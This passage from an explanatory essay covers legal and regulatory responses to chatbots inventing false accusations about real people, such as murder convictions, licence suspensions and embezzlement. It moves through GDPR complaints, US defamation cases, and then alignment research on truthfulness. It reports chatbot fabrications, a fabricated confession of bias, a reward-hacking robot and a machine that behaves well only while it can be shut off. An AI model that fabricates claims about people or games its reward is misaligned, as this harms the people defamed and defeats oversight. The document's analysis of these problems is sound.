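noyb's second complaint involved a much worse falsehood about a man with no public profile. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, had asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply described him as a father whose sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020. It went on to state that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of attempting to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

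Nobody had accused Holmen of a crime. But noyb (2025) pointed out in its complaint to the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025 that some details in the story were right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. Chance could explain part of this, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The model may also have learned a few facts about him in training. The right of access exists partly so that people can answer such questions, but noyb says OpenAI does not comply with it.

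When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply. noyb then asked Datatilsynet to make OpenAI do three things:

- delete the defamatory output;
- fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen;
- restrict its use of his data during the investigation and tell everyone who had received the output.

It also suggested a fine.

As far as the complaint shows, only Holmen had seen the story. noyb described the injury as his distress and the harm that might follow if the story spread in his home town. A defamation claim could fail on these facts, because the claimant normally has to show that the statement reached someone else. The accuracy principle has no such requirement, so privacy law can deal with a false statement before someone loses a job or a friend over it. It also covers many false statements that would never cause such harm.

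By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search. When asked about Holmen, the chatbot now looked him up and no longer called him a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that false data might still be inside the model and that OpenAI uses conversations for further training by default. It argues that Holmen could not be sure the story was gone unless the company retrained the whole model. The complaint adds that the original conversation still existed.

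Of these points, noyb could demonstrate only the surviving conversation. The model may never have held the murder story in any form and may have made it up when Holmen asked, as the invented chatbot did with Halloran's suspension. In that case, OpenAI could delete the transcript and the model might still invent a different crime the next day. The request for fine-tuning makes more sense, because fine-tuning would change how the model behaves. An alignment researcher would suggest the same kind of remedy, but noyb requested it on behalf of one man.

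### Is a warning enough?

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Its terms of use add that some output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb regards these warnings as an admission that the company is breaking the law.

The best argument for OpenAI is that accuracy depends on the data's purpose. If a bank records a customer's income as an estimate, the record is not inaccurate just because the true figure differs. If everyone understood a chatbot's answer as a plausible guess, a wrong guess might not be inaccurate data either.

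The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted part of this argument, noting that OpenAI processes the data to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it expected users to take the answers as fact, including answers about individuals. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse.

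That seems right about the warnings OpenAI was using. A notice that applies equally to every answer gives the reader no more reason to doubt the murder story than to doubt a figure for Norway's population. A warning attached to a specific claim, stating that the model had little basis for it, would be far more useful.

The taskforce did not explain what would be sufficient and offered only preliminary views while the national investigations continued. It also noticed that OpenAI was steering people who wanted a correction towards erasure instead, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Removing the story would probably be enough for Holmen, but someone who wants a chatbot to describe her career correctly would get much less than the GDPR promises.

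### Does the model contain the data?

The lawyers also disagree about where the personal data is. If it is in the model's parameters, OpenAI holds data about Schrems even when nobody asks about him. He could then demand access to it, and filtering the output would hide the error without correcting it. If only the output is personal data, OpenAI might meet its duties by blocking the false sentence.

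Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores numbers describing how fragments of words relate to one another, and that these numbers do not contain information about an identifiable person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

Ireland asked the EDPB for a common position two months later. In December, the board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information from the training text may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and people may be able to extract it. The board added that this information may be inaccurate because the model has inferred it statistically.

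A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training text is insignificant. This must be true both when someone attacks the model directly and when someone asks it ordinary questions, perhaps without looking for anything private. The authority has to consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use, so it should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training text and how well the model resisted known attacks. A developer that can't document this may be breaching its duty to demonstrate compliance, whatever the model contains. France's authority, the CNIL, takes a similar position. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the CNIL expects anyone who trains a model on personal data to carry out this analysis every time, even if it shows that the model is anonymous.

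The board's approach is more convincing than a blanket rule, since researchers have repeatedly extracted names and contact details from language models. But it was designed for memorised data and fits invented data less well. If Halloran appeared nowhere in the training text, the board's test would not count her, and a model that invented a suspension for her could still pass. The invented statement would be personal data once the model produced it, so she could complain about the output, but she would have a weak claim that the model itself held anything about her.

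The opinion also leaves the accuracy question mostly open. Ireland had asked about anonymity and about whether companies may train and run models on the basis of their "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data without consent. The board said that output filters and further training to suppress personal data could help a company justify its use of the data, but it did not decide whether these measures would correct an inaccurate birthday. It observed that output controls may not stop someone with direct access to a model from extracting data. That supports noyb's complaint that OpenAI merely hides false information. It is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original company's filter.

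The most drastic remedy in the opinion is deletion. If a developer has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, an authority can order it to erase the affected data. If that is impossible, the authority may be able to order the deletion of the entire dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The board was discussing models trained without a legal basis, and an authority seems very unlikely to order the deletion of a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one wrong birthday. The threat may still give regulators some leverage when they ask for smaller changes.

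### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT before any other European regulator. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI, it temporarily banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy. One of its concerns was that ChatGPT gave false information about people. In April, it agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made a set of changes, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

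Accuracy was not among the breaches behind the fine. The Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach;
- started training without identifying a legal basis for using personal data;
- given people inadequate information about what it was doing with their data;
- failed to check users' ages;
- not run an earlier publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered.

Even if the fine had survived, it would not have established that inventing facts about a person breaks the accuracy principle.

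On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) annulled the Garante's decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU deals with a single lead authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, however, the Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante had opened its proceedings three weeks earlier.

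The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a case moves to the new lead authority if no one has made a final decision yet. It also thought the Garante's distinction put things in the wrong order, since a judge would have to examine the breaches in detail before knowing which regulator could investigate them. Having decided this, the court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections or whether the company had broken the GDPR.

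Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga strongly criticised the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), arguing that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist when ChatGPT launched. Breaches that ended before February 2024 might therefore be beyond the reach of every regulator in Europe. They give the example of the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If it opened one a month before being fined, they argue, neither the fine nor any of the other pending cases would stand.

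The court was reasonably concerned about leaving regulators to argue over which breaches are finished. But a rule meant to give companies a single regulator should not leave them without one, and the GDPR is unclear about how to treat earlier conduct. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the ruling came out, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the court's full reasoning became available only on 28 May.

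Holmen's case has also gone to Ireland, although noyb tried to prevent this. It told Datatilsynet that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly employed sales and customer staff, that a LinkedIn search found only 22 employees, and that people in San Francisco made the decisions about the model. noyb suspected that OpenAI had opened the office to benefit from what it called the Irish DPC's "protection by inaction". By 30 June 2025, the DPC was the lead authority, according to noyb's case log, and the complaint was still pending ten months after noyb filed it.

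### What regulators won without a fine

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Italian decision was the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany also opened investigations in 2023. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik that ChatGPT had invented details about his life. None of these authorities had published a decision by March 2026.

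Regulators have had more success by threatening to stop a service or negotiating with its owner. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. The Garante also required OpenAI to let people have false information corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI responded with a form for requesting erasure. This change came closest to the accuracy principle, but Schrems's experience a year later suggests that it was of limited use to someone who wanted only one detail corrected.

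The Irish DPC, which noyb accuses of inaction, also won changes from Meta and X. In June 2024, it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the output. In August 2024, the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to end the practice permanently.

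These were real gains, and a fine years later might have achieved less. But most of them govern which data companies may use and what they must tell people. A company could comply with all of them and still run a chatbot that calls Holmen a murderer. Negotiated changes also leave no ruling for him to cite, so each new complainant has to make the legal argument from the beginning.

### Changing the GDPR

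While those complaints are pending, the EU is revising the law they rely on. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that supporters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for companies to justify training AI on such data.

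Member state governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the narrower definition but supported easier rules for AI training, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Irish minister Helen McEntee told reporters that the changes would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

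Digital rights advocates disagreed. In *AI* (2026), noyb accused the governments of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans and creating "massive loopholes for AI". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), published on the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, likewise described the governments' position as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. The governments still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the members on privacy.

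The decision to keep the current definition of personal data affects the dispute over what a model contains. Under a narrower definition, a developer could more easily have argued that its model's parameters were not personal data because it had no practical way to connect them to anyone. The sentence about Holmen would have been personal data under either definition, since it gives his full name.

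Easier training rules would mainly weaken objections to how companies obtain their data, such as the Garante's finding that OpenAI had no legal basis when it began. They would not, by themselves, entitle a company to publish false statements about the people in that data. If those rules become law, advocates will have to rely more on the accuracy principle, which no European authority has yet enforced against ChatGPT with a fine.

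## Fabrication treated as speech

In the United States, Ines Halloran would have no accuracy principle to rely on. Her lawyer would treat the chatbot's sentence about her licence as speech and probably sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. The lawyer would then have to establish whose speech it was, a question European privacy lawyers can mostly ignore. If it came from someone else, Section 230 probably protects the company that runs the chatbot. If it was the company's own speech, Halloran can sue, but she has to prove every element of defamation, and the company can raise the First Amendment in its defence.

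### Who created the statement?

An online service can lose Section 230 protection if it helps create the content at issue. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit held that this requires a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site had made such a contribution by requiring users to disclose characteristics that housing law forbids landlords to discriminate on.

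EFF applied the same test to chatbots in *Generative AI and Section 230*, a short briefing from February 2026. EFF thinks Section 230 protects the company when a chatbot simply gathers existing information, as a search engine does, even if that information is defamatory, but not when the chatbot fabricates harmful content.

This position follows from EFF's original argument for host immunity, which it has defended since the 1990s. A host needs protection because it cannot check what millions of strangers write, but no stranger wrote the sentence about Halloran. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, adds that the victim of a defamatory post can at least try to sue its author, but a chatbot's fabrication has no human author to sue. Baughman has an interest in this conclusion because she represents a man who is suing Google over its chatbot's output. But the libertarian magazine Reason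 also treats the chatbot as the speaker.

Others disagree. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* compares generative AI with the recommendation algorithms that courts have treated as neutral tools. In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, considered a version of that argument in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit that investors brought over fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The investors alleged that scammers had used a Meta tool that generates extra text and images from an advertiser's message. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had provided the inspiration but Meta had created the language. On the same day, he dismissed a companion case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers'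 advertisements.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that the tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. That objection is reasonable when a user supplies the lie, but much weaker when a man asks an innocent question about a dentist and the model produces the accusation.

EFF wants courts to decide such cases one at a time because it thinks Congress would struggle to write a law that protected users' rights. Senator Josh Hawley tried to pass a bill denying AI companies immunity, but Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). Court cases, though, can end before they settle anything. In June 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred the investors' state claims. His earlier ruling on Section 230 had addressed only their allegations, which will now never be tested at trial.

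### An answer that mixes search results with invention

EFF concedes that its line is hard to apply when an answer blends material from different sources. Suppose the chatbot searches the web before it answers the man's question about Halloran. It finds her practice's website, a blog post whose author writes "I suspect she overcharges", and a dental board notice suspending a different dentist. It replies that Halloran practises on Mill Street, that a blogger suspects her of overcharging, and that the board suspended her licence in 2019.

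The address is harmless. The chatbot has passed on the blogger's suspicion accurately, so EFF would apply Section 230, and Halloran would have to pursue the blogger. The suspension claim is harder to classify because nearly every word comes from a real notice. But it is defamatory only because the model attached Halloran's name to it, so under the material contribution test, the company should be responsible for it.

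A German court ruled on a similar mistake under different law. When people searched for two related publishing businesses with the word "scam", Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, said the businesses were known for dubious practices. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the system had confused them with other companies. The court held Google responsible and ordered it to remove the statements.

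A summary can also change the meaning without adding a fact. If the chatbot drops "I suspect" and states that Halloran overcharges, the accusation still comes from the blogger, but the chatbot now presents it as fact. American law often protects a suspicion as opinion, so removing those words may be what makes the sentence defamatory. There is a good argument that the company should be held responsible for removing them, but a court could also treat the sentence as an imperfect summary of someone else's claim.

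When a chatbot answers from memory, Halloran may be unable to find out whether it copied the claim from a page or made it up. Baughman argues that immunity should fail where a plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed before the chatbot produced it. Few people could prove that, because they would have to rule out the whole web. The company has the training data and the search records, so it would be fairer to make it identify a source if it wants immunity.

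Any such rule would also affect how developers build chatbots. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that immunity depends on technical details, such as whether a system only quotes its sources or writes new sentences about them. They warn courts to consider which designs a ruling will encourage. If the law protects quoting but not writing new sentences, a cautious company might make its chatbot quote sources when it discusses people. That would prevent many fabrications, but the chatbot could still repeat a blogger's lie without legal risk to the company.

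### What Halloran would have to prove

Even if Section 230 does not apply, Halloran still has to win a defamation case. The requirements vary by state, but there are generally four, and courts developed each of them with human writers and publishers in mind.

- **A false statement of fact.** The court considers how a reasonable reader would understand the words. A company will argue that people know chatbots make things up, especially if it warned them.
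- **Publication.** Someone other than Halloran must have received the statement. A newspaper prints the same accusation for everyone, but a chatbot produces each answer for one user, usually in private, and may phrase it differently the next time.
- **Fault.** A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A court can't question a model about what it knew, and normally nobody at the company has seen the sentence.
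- **Harm.** Some states presume harm from serious accusations, but others require evidence. A patient who quietly chooses another dentist leaves none.

The accuracy principle, on which Arve Hjalmar Holmen relied in Norway, avoids most of these difficulties.

### Why Walters lost

The first major American test was a poor one. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link, according to the ABA Journal. After further prompts, it generated a summary that falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the answer, established within about 90 minutes that it was false, and never published it.

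Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes her order at length.

Cason held, first, that the answer was not defamatory. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself did not believe it.

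Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Because Walters was a public figure, he also needed to show actual malice, and he could not.

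Third, he admitted that he had lost nothing, and he had not requested a retraction, which Georgia requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Goldman, a law professor, thought Walters should never have brought the case. Its facts are very different from Halloran's. The man who asked about her believed the answer and went elsewhere, and she is not a public figure.

The ruling on warnings could matter more widely. Walters had argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI because few defendants had ever shown more awareness of circulating false information, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. noyb makes much the same argument under the GDPR. Cason instead treated the warnings as evidence of care. A year earlier, the European taskforce on ChatGPT had found that they were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. These conclusions are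 compatible because defamation law depends on how a reader understands a statement, while the accuracy principle applies to the data itself.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the incentive this gives companies to warn users and reduce errors (AEI, 2025). But warning users is much cheaper than reducing errors. Goldman points out that if a general warning is enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail.

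The negligence ruling leaves more room for future claims, because a plaintiff could bring the evidence that Walters lacked, perhaps from researchers who measure how often different models invent facts. If a rival's model reliably declined to answer the same kind of question, a jury might well find that a reasonable developer would have built its model to do the same. Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

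### When the company already knows

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has tried to establish fault by telling companies about their chatbots' falsehoods. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Because the case settled, it produced no ruling that others could use.

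His case against Google has gone further. He complained publicly about its chatbot, then called Bard, in December 2023 and again the following February. An employee tried to help him and then resigned, telling him she had not succeeded. He sent two notices to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced after that, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had shot a man in the leg, and that a wife who never existed had accused him of stalking.

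On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she had no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The notices supported Starbuck's claim of actual malice, since the people responsible at Google might have known about the falsehoods and done nothing.

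This is a promising way to establish fault, although Adams did not know exactly what the notices contained. It also creates an incentive familiar to free-expression lawyers. A company that receives a complaint could fix the particular falsehood, if it knows how, or stop its chatbot from discussing the complainant at all. OpenAI said that blocking was all it could do about Max Schrems's birthday, and blocking would work equally well for a politician who wanted to hide a true story.

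Adams was more generous about the chatbot's own statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly rely on a chatbot he accused of constant falsehood. Adams replied that, at this stage, she had to accept anything possible that favoured Starbuck, and that an AI tool might be able to examine its own programming.

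Both statements are probably fabrications too. A chatbot does not normally have access to a count of everyone who has received a certain kind of answer, and it can generate a false confession of bias as easily as a false criminal record. Adams left Google free to prove this later. Volokh and Bambauer point out in *Can AI Libel You?* that Delaware has unusually permissive rules on what a plaintiff must allege at the start. The ruling therefore allows Starbuck to look for evidence, but it does not mean that he has a strong case.

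Google did not raise Section 230 in this motion, and it assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory. The court may therefore rule on fault without deciding who created the words.

### A plaintiff with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a more conventional claim. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI Overview cited several sources for this statement, none of which contained it.

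If that is true, the case is nearly the clearest example on EFF's side of the line, because the links prove only that the system searched. It also lacks most of the weaknesses of Walters's case. Customers believed the statement, and one cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told them it was false. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The company does not appear to be a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones for these reasons.

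Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, where large companies usually prefer to be sued. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. A Minnesota state court will now have to decide whether Google is liable.

### Garcia and the question of whether output is speech

All these plaintiffs treat a chatbot's answer as a statement that someone can publish. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit rather than a fabrication case, both sides had to argue about whether a chatbot's answers were speech at all. Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing that the product was defective and that the company should have warned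 users.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and users' right to receive it. Courts have often used similar reasoning to reject suits that blame films or video games for deaths.

Encode and two other youth groups filed an amicus brief against dismissal. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression* (2025) stressed that the question was new and that the court should first establish how the technology works, who controls it and how young users perceive it. Grigic, one of the law students who drafted the brief, explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that it also argued against treating the output as speech, because a model generates text statistically, without human intent or any purpose of expression. The brief compared this with copyright law, which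 does not protect works that no human made. These arguments fit together awkwardly, because saying that there is no human intent behind the output already answers part of the question about who controls it.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, according to the Free Speech Center. The defendants had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She allowed the claims about defective design and failure to warn, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

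Free-speech lawyers were unhappy with the reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought she was plainly uncomfortable with the question. She recognised a right to receive speech but declined to say whether chatbot output is speech, which seems odd. However, she ruled only on a motion to dismiss, and did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment.

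CDT and EFF entered the case that June, after the ruling. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), they took no view on whether Garcia should win, but asked Conway to let an appeals court consider the speech question immediately. They feared that even a temporary ruling would encourage legislators to control what chatbots tell people. Their examples included a law requiring chatbots to "teach the controversy" about evolution and one forbidding them to write wedding vows for same-sex couples.

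CDT and EFF therefore disagreed with the youth groups less than it seems. They accepted that companies may be liable for what chatbots do, and Encode did not ask for power to censor chatbots. But Encode saw immunity as the immediate danger because it could leave children unprotected for decades, while CDT and EFF were more afraid of what the government might do if chatbot output had no constitutional protection.

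Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, and the court closed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

### Is training a form of editing?

In their brief, CDT and EFF describe chatbot training in a way that many alignment researchers would find strange. They describe a chain of human expression that begins when a developer selects the training data and continues through reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the developer instructs the people who rate the answers. The developer might tell them to prefer plain language, or to mark down answers that explain how to get an abortion. EFF gives the example of rewarding answers that agree with the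 scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it. CDT and EFF call these "curatorial choices" and compare them with a cable company's choice of channels, which the Supreme Court treats as speech.

For the method, they cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers about getting a model to do what people ask. Henderson and colleagues likewise describe how researchers probe models for harmful output, including false accusations, and then look for "a fix for this behavior". An alignment researcher who trains a model to stop inventing criminal records has no message about Ines Halloran to express, and will usually see the work as repairing a fault.

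Both descriptions can be accurate, because developers use the same technique for different purposes. Teaching a model to take a side on abortion is clearly a choice about what to tell people, while teaching it to add correctly is hard to describe as an opinion. Training a model to admit ignorance falls somewhere in between, because it corrects a fault but also requires a company to decide how doubtful its chatbot should sound, and some users will prefer a direct guess.

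If training is editorial expression, a chatbot company somewhat resembles a newspaper, in that the Constitution protects its words but it can be liable for defamation. This is consistent with EFF's position on Section 230. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own under the First Amendment should not be able to deny that they are its own when someone sues.

A developer could still claim a chatbot's sentence as its own expression while denying any fault for what the sentence says. CDT and EFF argue that a developer can have a speech interest in an answer without specific control over what it says. The same lack of control helps the developer in a defamation case, because none of its staff knew what the model would say about Halloran. A newspaper that makes an honest mistake can also claim the speech and deny fault, but it usually has a reporter and an editor whose care a court can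 examine.

### Could a law require chatbots to admit uncertainty?

Suppose a state required chatbots to say "I don't know" when they had no good basis for an answer. The law would address fabrication directly, before anyone had to prove harm. Whether it would survive a First Amendment challenge might depend on which description of training the court accepted.

If training counts as repair, the law is like a rule requiring petrol pumps to measure accurately. It does not favour any opinion, and it applies equally to dentists and senators. A chatbot that says it has no information about Halloran does not suppress anyone's ideas, and its user learns something about how far to trust it. EFF itself says that the First Amendment allows chatbot regulation that is properly tailored to the harm.

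If training a chatbot counts as editing, a state that requires chatbots to express doubt is telling a publisher how confident to sound. American courts are suspicious of laws that compel speech, but since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, they have been more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its services. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes might fit that exception, but it would do very little, as OpenAI's existing warnings show. A requirement to include an admission of doubt in an answer about a politician fits the exception less well, because the answer is not an advertisement.

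In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) avoids the dispute about training. He argues that the First Amendment should cover chatbot output because people have a right to receive it, whatever the developer intended, but that it should not prevent the state from regulating how the product works. A court would have to decide whether a law targets the output or the way the product works. He admits that this is hardest for chatbots, whose design often consists of their output. A duty to disclose uncertainty raises this difficulty, since the state would be regulating the system's reliability by changing its words.

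The best argument against such a law is practical, because an official has to know the right answer to decide whether a chatbot was too confident. The dental board can confirm a licence suspension, but it is much harder to confirm whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, a theory that CDT and EFF give as an example of what officials might want chatbots to suppress. A government could call a claim it disliked "uncertain" and present the resulting rule as a safety standard. Companies might also protect themselves by making their chatbots express doubt about everything, including a politician's real criminal conviction, just as hosts delete true posts out of caution.

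A narrower law would have a better chance. It could cover only claims that can be checked against public records, such as convictions and professional suspensions, and judge a model on many answers instead of punishing a single one. It would also have to count unnecessary refusals as failures, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by never answering. Free-expression lawyers might still object to the state writing the test. But the law would leave companies free to take positions on abortion or climate change, and someone looking for a dentist would be less likely to read about a suspension that never happened.

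## Fabrication treated as a failure of training

A law that judged a chatbot on many answers at once would need a test, and alignment researchers have been writing such tests since 2021. They started because they wanted to know whether training gives a model the behaviour its developers intended, not because of damaged reputations. A made-up licence suspension is a small, checkable case in which training failed to do so.

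### From paperclips to false statements

The worry is older than chatbots. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a very capable machine could do enormous damage without malice, by pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly. In Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds that a machine with bad goals might behave well for as long as people could still switch it off, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

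In 2008, Yudkowsky told a story, probably a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The army had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The story describes the problem well because the network did exactly what its training rewarded, and nobody noticed the difference until it was given new pictures.

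*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, moved the discussion to systems that engineers could already build. Their running example is a cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may earn the most by switching off its camera. They also warned that systems can stay confident when given unfamiliar input. Some of the six had seen this happen when speech recognisers trained on clear recordings were given noisy ones.

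False statements became a separate research subject in 2021, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common myth or misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they had learned the myths better. Most of these errors were copied rather than fabricated, but they clearly showed that a model can get better at predicting what people write while getting worse at telling the truth.

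A month later, Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and others proposed standards for AI speech in *Truthful AI*. They wanted developers to avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that a system should have been able to avoid, whether or not it had anything like an intention to deceive. They also wanted institutions to check models before and after release. They warned that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship, a danger free-expression lawyers would recognise.

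### Why a wrong birthday matters

Alignment researchers see ChatGPT's error about Max Schrems's birthday as evidence about a training method. Developers want true answers, have strong commercial reasons to get them, and can check whether an answer is true. If their training still produces confident guesses, it seems unlikely to do better with aims that are harder to check, such as giving sound advice on a question no human expert can answer.

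Researchers also use false statements as a stand-in for deception by systems more capable than their overseers, which they can't yet study safely or easily. They can test methods for catching a model that makes unfounded claims on simple facts such as people's birthdays now, while humans still know the right answers.

Fabrication is an imperfect stand-in for deception. A model that guesses a date is not hiding anything, and a fix for guessing might do nothing about a system that has the right answer and conceals it. Invented birthdays show that training can miss even a simple target, but training a model to stop inventing them would be little evidence that Bostrom's well-behaved machine is safe.

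### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

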